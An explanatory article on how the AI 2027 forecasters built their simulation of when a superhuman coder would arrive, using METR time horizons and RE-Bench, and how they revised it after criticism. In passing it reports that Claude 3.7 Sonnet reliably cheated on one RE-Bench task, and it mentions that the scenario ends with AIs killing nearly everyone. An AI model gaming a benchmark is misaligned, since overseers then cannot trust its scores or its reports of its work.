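# How the AI 2027 Forecasters Revised Their Timelines Model After Public Criticism

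## The forecast and the measurements behind it

In April 2025, a small American research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how artificial intelligence might develop. In the story, AI systems take over the programming work of a leading AI company in early 2027, speed up research on their own successors, and surpass humans at every task by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, they kill nearly everyone in 2030. One of the story's several research supplements, the timelines forecast, used a computer simulation to estimate when AI would first outperform the best human programmers.

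Critics, chiefly a physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal, found errors in the simulation's code and objected to its curves and to how the authors had presented them. The authors fixed some of these problems and disputed the rest. In December 2025 they replaced the model with one whose medians were three to five years later, and in 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier.

### The people

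Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, and he later worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. The new organisation's first project was a sequel to that post, AI 2027. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's prose, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the 2021 post got a great deal right two years before ChatGPT existed, but also got some things wrong, such as predicting a flood of AI propaganda that never came. That record probably explains some of the attention the sequel received.

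Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote *Timelines Forecast* (2025). Lifland, who specialised in the timelines, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Jurkovic worked at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and had co-authored the METR study from which the forecast took its main trend. Lifland had given METR comments on a draft of that study. The forecasters therefore knew the data well, but they weren't fully independent of it.

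FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates from three professional forecasters, who expected slower progress. In their account, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, they warned that forecasting with a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

### How the forecast relates to the story

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain finishes Agent-3, the first superhuman coder, in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times human speed. The company's progress on algorithms is then four times as fast as it would be with humans alone. The rest of the plot follows from this milestone.

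A reader might well assume that the simulation produced this date and that the writers then built a story around it. The order was different. Lifland described it in 2026 on a podcast about AI safety, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote a first draft in early 2024, when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do all human cognitive work. The timelines forecast came later. By then, moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. (Alexander had admitted at the launch that changing the year "would be annoying".)

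The simulation did not produce the 2027 date, so an error in it cannot show that the date is wrong. But anyone who took the simulation as independent support for 2027 was relying on a model that the forecasters built after they had settled on the date.

The timelines model influenced its authors' own forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, early versions of the model helped move Lifland's median for human-level AI from 2035 to 2032 in late 2024. A few weeks later, the argument behind one of the model's two methods helped move Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2028.

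### What the forecast was a forecast of

A superhuman coder, or SC, is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the company must be able to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and that each agent must on average finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 such agents.

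The definition covers running experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running, although the two authors guessed that the first SC would be at least middling at that too. They were forecasting the date when a company first has such a system internally, which may be before the public hears of it.

Nobody knows the inputs to such a forecast exactly, so the forecasters used a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, a forecaster gives a range for each input, such as how fast AI abilities are growing and how much further they need to grow. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times with new draws. The result is a set of dates, with more falling in some years than in others.

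There are several ways to boil such a heap down to one year, and they can disagree badly. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. Here is a small invented example:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 17% | 23% |
| 2028 | 13% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
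| 2030 | 7% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 72% |
| 2036 or later, or never | 28% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since its 17% is the highest probability of any single year. The median falls in 2030. Someone who holds this view can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also put the chance of a later arrival at 77%. The median can also change without the mode. Moving three percentage points each from 2028, 2029 and 2030 to the last row would shift the median to 2032 and leave the mode at 2027.

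The actual forecasts had this lopsided shape. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gave 2027 as the mode of its fuller simulation. The medians were October 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, December 2028 with Lifland's and January 2032 with FutureSearch's. The forecasters' final judgments, which also allowed for influences outside the model such as geopolitics, were later still. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning that about one future in five goes at least that quickly.

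In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why the forecast's tail should stretch to the right, toward later dates. Some surprises would speed up AI progress, but a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could slow it down by much more. A story that always takes the most plausible next step leaves out such events because each is unlikely, even though something of the kind will probably happen. Harms put the median at about 2030 or 2031 and predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

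### METR's time horizons

The forecasters took their measure of AI coding ability and its rate of improvement from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study that Jurkovic had worked on. The study rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled human needs. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

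METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR timed software, machine-learning and security professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the length of each task, but had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

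AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and for each AI the researchers fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and zero into one half, so an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task exactly as long as its horizon. For an 80% chance, β times the bracket must equal log 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The April 2025 forecast used the 80% horizon and started from 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models.

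The horizons rise along a nearly straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which METR added in a revision after the forecast came out, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that the doubling time in the original figures was 212 days, or about seven months, and 213 days at 80% success. With o3 included, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

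The most recent part of the trend line looks steeper, but how much steeper is uncertain. AI 2027 gave a doubling time of four months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic put it at three and a half months and noted that it rested on few data points. The revised METR study gives 143 days, or nearly five months. That figure is based on only seven frontier models, so Kwa and colleagues said they had low confidence in the recent trend. They suggested one possible cause for the faster growth, which is that companies had begun to train models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. That training might continue to produce gains, or the gain might have been a one-time improvement.

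A few months' difference in doubling time moves the forecast date by years. A time horizon of 15 minutes must double a little over nine times to reach a working month of 167 hours, which takes five and a half years at seven months per doubling and about three years at four months. Errors in the measured horizons matter much less. METR's plain-language announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), calculates that getting every horizon wrong by a factor of ten would shift the arrival date by only about two years. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the doubling time, which was least certain for the years that seemed most relevant.

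Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The models of 2024 were crossing that easier range, with METR's figures running from about 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 39 for o1. The measuring scale may therefore account for some of the apparent speed-up, but probably not all of it, since o3 was past that range and still above the long-run line.

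METR's time horizons also depend on whose time is counted. On a handful of real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AIs' results fitted the contractors' times better. An SC has to match the best engineer at a company, working on code that engineer knows well. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore had to guess what horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to an SC, and their guesses differed greatly.

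METR's chart has calendar time along the bottom, but AIs improve because companies spend more computing power on training and find better algorithms. Effective compute combines the two in one number, the amount of computing power a fixed reference method would need to match a given AI. If a company uses four times as much computing power as before, and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, effective compute grows twelvefold. The December 2025 model uses effective compute because the same gain takes fewer months once AI starts to speed up the research itself.

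### RE-Bench

Seven of METR's 170 tasks come from RE-Bench, a separate METR test of machine-learning research. They are open-ended and should take an expert about eight hours each. One task is to write fast code for a graphics chip, another is to repair a language model with scrambled word representations, and a third is to turn GPT-2, a small, old model, into a decent chatbot. Scores keep rising as the work improves, with no point at which a task is complete. The median human run scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

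Lifland and Jurkovic liked RE-Bench because its tasks resemble the work of engineers at AI companies and because an AI can score well above the human level on them. They used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one that a model could pass by luck with enough tries and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 on the five when it could make several attempts and keep the best. That score seems close to what a human expert achieves in a full day, in large part because the model was allowed repeated attempts. In METR's own study, which covered all seven tasks, single runs of the same model matched the average eight-hour human score only 4% of the time.

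The forecasters counted RE-Bench as saturated at a score of 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human runs. They did not think an AI that reached this score would be a superhuman coder (SC), because RE-Bench tasks require little background knowledge and no familiarity with a large existing codebase, and a working engineer needs both. They relied largely on judgment to estimate how long it would take to get from saturating RE-Bench to SC.

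## How the April 2025 model worked

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive in two ways. Their time-horizon method extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AIs can complete until the tasks are long enough to qualify as SC. Their benchmarks-and-gaps method estimates when AIs will saturate RE-Bench, then adds time for each part of real engineering work that RE-Bench leaves out. Lifland gave the second method much more weight because it estimates these extra difficulties one by one, while the time-horizon method can account for them only by requiring a longer horizon.

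Both methods estimate how much AI progress remains before SC and how quickly AI companies will make it, with AI speeding up the research along the way. Both assume no catastrophe, government slowdown or serious supply disruption. The program is about 300 lines long, according to *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The user uvafan posted it publicly as *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, so anyone can enter their own values in a file and rerun either method. FutureSearch used the code to try different assumptions.

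### The time-horizon method

Every run of the simulation starts from exactly 15 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, although METR's measurement had a margin of error.

Lifland set the SC threshold, the time horizon that would amount to SC, by starting with real jobs at AI companies. He guessed that an AI would need to handle six-month tasks, with an 80% range from one week to 12 years. He then converted this into a horizon on METR's tasks, raising the requirement because those tasks give clearer feedback than real work and because METR's human testers were slower than a company's best engineers. His median became 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

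Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, with a range from 16 hours to two working years. He pointed out that METR's human testers would score a time horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI might therefore outperform people at many coding tasks long before it could complete a ten-year project.

Both forecasters used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months, its figure of 3.5 months since 2024, and a trend of about 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The SWE-bench trend may overstate the pace of progress because, as Kwa and colleagues noted, the time estimates for the easier tasks may be too low.

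A doubling time of 4.5 months need not stay at 4.5 months. The forecasters allowed for three kinds of growth, which differ in the doubling factor d, the ratio of each doubling's length to that of the one before:

| Growth of the time horizon | d | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: every doubling takes equally long | 1 | 45% | 50% |
| Superexponential: each doubling takes 10% less time | 0.9 | 45% | 40% |
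| Subexponential: each doubling takes 10% more time | 1.1 | 10% | 10% |

Lifland said on AXRP in 2026 that he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he gave the two main possibilities similar weight because he didn't know of much empirical support and many other people disagreed. The simulation drew the kind of growth at random in each run but always used the same 10%.

From these inputs, the number of doublings n is the base-2 logarithm of the SC threshold divided by 15 minutes. If the first doubling takes T months, the total is a geometric series:

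T + Td + Td² + … + Td^(n−1) = T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

With d equal to 1, every term is the same and the total is simply T times n.

Lifland's median threshold was ten years. The forecasters counted all durations in working time, with 40 hours to a week and 2,000 to a year, so ten years is 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the tenth takes 1.7 months, the sixteenth takes 0.9, and the total falls to 37 months. Neither total accounts for any help that AI gives to AI research.

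(The convention about hours matters a little. Anyone who counted all 8,760 hours in a year would need about two more doublings, which would add nearly ten months to the exponential case and less than two to the superexponential one.)

The same sums with both forecasters' median thresholds come out as follows:

| | Lifland: 10 years | Jurkovic: 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in working hours | 20,000 | about 250 |
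| Doublings from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10 |
| Exponential growth | 73 months | 45 months |
| Superexponential growth | 37 months | 29 months |
| Subexponential growth | 168 months | 71 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That adds 28 months with exponential growth but only eight with superexponential growth, because the extra doublings come at the end, when they are quickest. On the superexponential curve, any threshold, however high, is reached within 45 months, a property that critics later attacked. The forecasters' disagreement about what an SC needs therefore mattered much less in the superexponential runs, while the choice of curve changed Lifland's result by three years.

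### From progress to calendar dates

An AI that can do ten-year tasks at human speed and cost must still become faster and cheaper to count as an SC. The forecasters added a median of four months for this, with an 80% range from half a month to 30 months. They had estimated about seven months to get from human speed and cost to SC, but cut the figure because the AIs in METR's tests were already about five times as fast as people and five to ten times as cheap on average. In the worked example, the added four months bring the totals to 77 and 41 months.

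These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the forecasters called 2024-months. They expected the pace to rise as AI did more of the research, so the simulation included a research speedup, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI help. The speedup began at about 1.1, based on Jurkovic's guess that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress between 3% and 30% faster. For the time when SC arrives, Lifland's median estimate of the speedup was 8.5 (80% range 2.5 to 40), and Jurkovic's was 5.5 (2 to 20).

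In the model, AI help sped up only algorithmic progress. The forecasters assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that computing power would keep growing at its usual pace. The code therefore averaged the research speedup with 1. A research speedup of 8.5 made overall progress (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75, times as fast as in 2024.

The code simulated one day at a time. For each day, it calculated the current pace of progress, added that day's progress to a running total, and raised the speedup based on the fraction of the way to SC completed so far. It stopped when the total reached the required number of 2024-months. The speedup grew exponentially from its starting value to its final value, but a bug in the formula made the early speedups too large.

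According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the time-horizon method needed a median of roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate. With Lifland's median speedups, the published code covers that progress in about 31 calendar months.

In the worked example, the exponential case shrinks from 77 months to about 40, and the superexponential case from 41 months to about 21. The simulation then subtracts a little over a month because AI companies' internal models are better than the ones METR can test. Counting from April 2025, SC arrives around July 2028 with exponential growth and around December 2026 with superexponential growth.

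Each of these median-parameter dates comes from a single run with every input set to its median. Lifland's model median, from the full simulation, was August 2027, and the single most likely year was 2026. The median falls between the two dates, as expected when both kinds of growth have a weight of 45%. The two methods can give different dates, but the AI Futures Project checked and found that using median inputs made little difference here.

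### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range of September 2025 to January 2031 for when AIs would saturate RE-Bench. Jurkovic gave a much narrower one, from August 2025 to November 2026. The forecasters had also fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used their own ranges instead of the curve's output.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench can match the best humans on eight-hour tasks, but not reliably. Lifland guessed that it would succeed on about 60% of them. METR's 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so he estimated that going from 60% to 80% reliability would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 3.5, to roughly two and a half hours.

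From there the horizon has to grow to a lower threshold than in the time-horizon method. The AI must complete software projects that change up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and automatic tests to check the work. The forecasters described these as projects of about a month, but the range they entered, from 8 to 1,000 working hours, has a median of only about 90 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same range, though they disagreed widely on the threshold for SC itself. Their choices may be consistent, because Lifland's ten years included an allowance for everything METR's tasks leave out, which he estimated separately here. The horizon here is also measured against top experts, who need less time for a given task than the people METR recruited.

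The forecasters expected the horizon to double every three months at this stage, with an 80% range from half a month to 18 months. Going from two and a half hours to 90 hours takes about five doublings, or 15 months. The simulation, which drew from the full ranges, gave medians of 18 months for Lifland and 16 for Jurkovic. The forecasters had shortened the doubling time partly because growth might be superexponential, but they also used the shorter time in the exponential runs. The AI Futures Project later agreed with titotal that this was not ideal, but said it had little effect on the result.

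Six more gaps separate such an AI from an SC. The forecasters arranged the gaps so that each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so they could add up the times. The table gives the median length of each gap in 2024-months, with the 80% range in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must now do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete the projects described above | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
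| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Manage with a vague description and no tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
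| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Overcome whatever the forecasters failed to think of | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

Lifland's medians for the gaps after the time-horizon step add up to 24.5 months, Jurkovic's to 16.6 and FutureSearch's to about 62. The median of the simulated totals is higher than the sum of the medians, because the ranges stretch much further upward than downward. The simulation also drew the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, on the reasoning that if one of these abilities is hard to achieve, the others probably will be too. Long gaps therefore tend to occur together, which helps explain the results' long tail of late dates.

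The lengths of the gaps came partly from data and partly from guesswork. For engineering complexity, Lifland judged that moving to larger codebases was equivalent to making the task four times as large, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, that would take six months, but he halved the estimate to three because nothing else about the task was getting harder. titotal pointed out that doublings in a superexponential run would take much less than three months by then, so the estimate was inconsistent with the rest of the simulation. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be true. The error can't have mattered much, because the whole gap was only three months long.

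FutureSearch disagreed most about the feedback gap. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score at any time, and AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, against 3.4 times for human experts. Real engineering projects seldom offer such frequent feedback. Jurkovic looked at METR's data on "messier" tasks, which have less structure and less feedback. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best AIs did as well on the messier ones as earlier AIs had on the tidier ones 15 months before. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. He thought that an AI able to complete long projects would already have closed about half of the gap, so he estimated the remaining gap at three months.

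Lifland also expected most of the skill to carry over from long projects with good feedback to vaguer ones. He used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to help combine several rough ranges into one of 0.8 to 45 months. But he admitted that progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him without changing real work as much as he would have expected.

FutureSearch gave that observation more weight. Its forecasters argued in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that if a project takes a person six months, developing an AI to do it can hardly take much less, because researchers would need about that long to produce training examples or check the AI's work. This is a good reason to doubt a gap of three months, but the argument assumes that AI companies need examples of whole projects. If training on shorter tasks carries over to longer ones, as Lifland and Jurkovic expected, the delay disappears.

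The estimate for cost and speed had the most data behind it. Epoch AI, a research group, had found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. On RE-Bench, Lifland saw a tenfold fall in about four months, though he suspected this was unusually fast. FutureSearch expected prices to fall only about tenfold a year from then on, so it allowed twice as long as Lifland did.

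The simulation then converted the total from 2024-months to calendar time in the same way as before. The research speedup again rose to 8.5 for Lifland and 5.5 for Jurkovic. According to titotal's reading of the simulation's output, Lifland's median would have been four years later without the speedups.

The forecasters also allowed for a slowdown. If SC has not arrived by about 2028, AI companies may no longer be able to hire researchers as quickly, and from 2029 they may struggle to keep increasing their spending on computing power. To reflect this, the forecasters halved the pace of human-driven progress. The overall pace falls by less than half because AI would by then be doing some of the work. For example, a pace of 2 drops to about 1.2.

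### Which inputs the forecasters measured and which they judged

METR measured the 15-minute starting horizon, the past doubling times and the RE-Bench scores, and Epoch AI measured the fall in prices. The forecasters chose nearly everything else, including the SC thresholds, the weights on the three kinds of growth, the 10% change per doubling, the saturation dates, the research speedup at SC and most of the gap lengths. Even the doubling time was partly a judgment, because they had to decide which period of METR's data to trust.

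The inputs set by judgment also affected the result more than the measured ones. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon had been 30 minutes, the worked example would need one fewer doubling, saving at most 4.5 months. Lifland's 80% range for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years. With exponential growth and no research speedup, going from the bottom of that range to the top raises the total from 42 months to 104.

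titotal objected that the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can validate them. Lifland and Jurkovic had anticipated part of this. Each gap ends at a milestone that someone could in principle test, which makes the estimates real predictions, but they conceded that no benchmark existed that could settle them. Readers in April 2025 therefore had no way to find out whether Lifland's six months for feedback loops was a better estimate than FutureSearch's eighteen. They could only compare the arguments.

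### The original results

The table gives the median date for SC, with the 80% range in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | August 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | December 2028 (2025–after 2050) | October 2027 (2025–2044) | January 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

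Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians from the time-horizon method fall in the same year, even though Lifland required a horizon 80 times as long. Superexponential growth and the research speedup both help narrow the difference, because they make progress faster as AIs approach SC. The benchmarks-and-gaps medians are further apart, with FutureSearch's more than three years later than Lifland's. FutureSearch roughly agreed with the others about when AIs would saturate RE-Bench. Its later date came mainly from the gaps, above all feedback loops and unforeseen difficulties, where it expected trouble in getting many AI agents to communicate and divide up the work.

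The forecasters published no calculation for the all-things-considered forecasts in the bottom row. FutureSearch moved its median nearly two years later, to November 2033. Lifland moved his from December 2028 to 2030 because he thought the factors missing from the models were more likely to delay SC than hasten it.

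## The first corrections, April to June 2025

The AI Futures Project released AI 2027 with an offer to pay people who found fault with it. In its later reply to titotal, the project said it had advertised the offer because it expected the timelines model to contain errors. The project's *About Us* page lists the terms: $100 for an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind about a forecast important enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Anyone who disagreed with a forecast could also propose a bet.

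Peter Johnson and titotal, two critics of the timelines model, received $500 each. Johnson's objections led to an update of the model dated 7 May 2025. Lifland promised titotal the money on 19 June, the day titotal's critique appeared.

The team confirmed two bets in the first weeks. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder (SC) would exist by the end of 2028. Those odds were roughly fair by Kokotajlo's median of 2028 but favored Basch by Lifland's median of 2030. Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 by betting that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. Most of the other offers depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028, and the team didn't want to keep betting on the same question. The bets would take years to settle, so any quick corrections had to come from the bounties.

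### Newman and the limits on speeding up research

Steve Newman, one of the people who had reviewed the scenario before its release, published his objections in April as *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering. If a fraction f of a job stays at its old speed and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

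The result never exceeds 1/f, however large s becomes. If a tenth of the work cannot go faster, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast.

Newman mainly criticised the companion forecast of what happens after the superhuman coder (SC) milestone. As the AI Futures Project summarised his argument, that forecast puts full superintelligence about a hundred years away without AI help and about a year away with it, which requires research to go some 250 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that speedup is impossible if even 0.4% of the work stays at human speed. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck and suggested the gap between benchmark scores and real work as a possible one.

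The timelines model makes a milder assumption of the same kind. Lifland's median estimate of the research speedup when SC arrives was 8.5x, which requires that less than 12% of algorithmic research stay at human speed. Jurkovic's was 5.5x, for which the limit is 18%. These limits are hard to meet because an SC need not be good at choosing experiments.

Newman also thought the forecasters' picture of AI research was too simple, because research involves many different tasks. The team answered both points by endorsing a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, another of the scenario's reviewers. Greenblatt asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than normal. He argued that mathematics would surely advance more than a thousand times as fast, since the copies could do every task the humans did. Likewise, if AIs were better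 than the best human researchers at everything, humans would not slow down any step of AI research. Greenblatt thought the serious limit was computing power for experiments, though he guessed that much better judgment about which experiments to run could make the same computing power over 100 times as useful.

That answer is reasonable for AIs that surpass human researchers, but SCs do not surpass them. Greenblatt conceded that the variety of tasks limits the speedup from SCs, but doubted that this would change the final result much. Newman's objection therefore still partly applies to the timelines model. At most, it could add back the four years or so that the speedups took off Lifland's median in his preferred method.

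Newman also cited Hofstadter's law as an objection. The law is a joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. In a reply under the post, one AI 2027 author rejected the bottleneck argument for Greenblatt's reasons but called this objection reasonable. Estimating a series of gaps and adding them up is much like planning a project, and projects usually take longer than planned.

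### Reliability and tariffs

Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, objected that doing well on coding benchmarks is much easier than being a good coder. Lifland replied that the benchmarks-and-gaps method is meant to estimate that difference. Philip answered that the forecasters had left out companies' private data and know-how, and that an 80% success rate would be shockingly low for an AI working alone on anything critical.

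On METR's fitted curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a fortieth of the 80% horizon. Requiring 99% reliability instead of 80% would therefore add more than five doublings, or about two years of exponential growth at 4.5 months per doubling. But an SC only has to match human programmers, who also fail at some tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that an AI as well-rounded as a human workforce would need a success rate somewhat below 50% on METR's tasks, while today's AIs, which are much more uneven, might need over 90%. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 80% because they expected an SC to be less uneven than today's AIs, but they called the figure highly uncertain.

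The commentator Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15–17% or more. The team replied that the computing power behind the largest AIs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 17% is about six weeks of growth. They allowed for a delay of a few months and thought a full recession could matter more.

### Johnson's test

Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, tested the model by changing its inputs. According to titotal, he lowered only the starting time horizon, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for SC was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. Johnson said the model would predict human-level AI within a few years even from an absurdly low starting ability.

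The superexponential curve explains the result, because it reaches any threshold within 45 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, which take more than 13 extra years with exponential growth but only eight extra months on the superexponential curve. Nearly half of Lifland's runs were superexponential, so they changed little. Those runs determined the peak of the forecast and most of its earlier half. The starting horizon still affected the median, which moved by about eight years.

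The AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented superexponential growth in a "quick-and-dirty way" that doesn't work for arbitrary starting points. It still considered such growth a real possibility for the AIs of 2025, citing a recent speed-up in progress and the argument that skill at long tasks carries over to still longer ones. Neither reason would apply if the starting point were a sloth. The team also pointed out that the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which it trusted more, depended much less on the assumption of superexponential growth, and it agreed to make the assumption's influence clearer to readers.

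Johnson also accused the forecasters of counting the same evidence twice. They cited the recent acceleration in METR's data as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but AI help with research, which they modelled separately, might have caused that acceleration. By the forecasters' own estimates, AI help could have caused only a little of it, because a research speedup of 1.1 makes overall progress about 5% faster, while METR's doubling time had fallen by nearly half.

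### The May 2025 update

Lifland revised both methods and described the changes in an appendix to his forecast with Jurkovic. He credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes, but noted that neither Johnson nor his own co-authors necessarily endorsed the result. The table shows how each change affected Lifland's median date for SC.

| Change | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks-and-gaps method |
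|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth may begin at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | No change | 4 months later |
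| New forecast of growth in computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the doubling factor d | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The separate effects don't add up to the totals because Lifland estimated each one from 5,000 random runs, which left errors of a month or two.

The largest change was to how the model converts research effort into progress. In the April version, a research speedup of 8.5 made algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. The new version combines the work of human and AI researchers with computing power to give a total research effort, which it adds to a research stock, the sum of all effort so far. Each doubling of the stock produces the same amount of progress, so further progress takes more effort as the stock grows. Lifland took the doubling assumption from an earlier model by Tom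 Davidson.

Suppose the stock would double in a year without AI help. If AI multiplies effort by 8.5 all year, the stock grows from 1 to 9.5, which is about 3.2 doublings. The April formula would have given 8.5 doublings. Progress starts at 8.5 times the normal pace but falls to less than twice the normal pace by the end of the year, because the stock has grown so large. Progress can stay fast only if the speedup keeps growing. This change also partly addresses Newman's complaint that the model of research was too simple.

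Lifland made two changes to how the model handles superexponential growth. First, he let the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last vary between runs, instead of fixing it at 10%. This made little difference to the medians. Second, he let the acceleration start later. In the new time-horizon method, 25% of runs are superexponential from the beginning, down from 45%. Most of the others start exponential and switch at a longer horizon, which the program draws at random. About 90% of runs become superexponential if they go on long enough, and the remaining 10% are subexponential.

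A run has about a 15% chance of switching to superexponential growth at a horizon of 0.045 months, or roughly one working day. With the April median inputs and no research speedup, a run that switches there takes about 54 months to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, compared with 37 for a run that accelerates from the start and 73 for one that never does. Because runs that switch later take longer than runs that accelerate from the start, the median could move later even though the share of superexponential runs doubled. The benchmarks-and-gaps median moved slightly earlier because that method starts extrapolating from a longer horizon, where the new schedule makes superexponential growth more likely.

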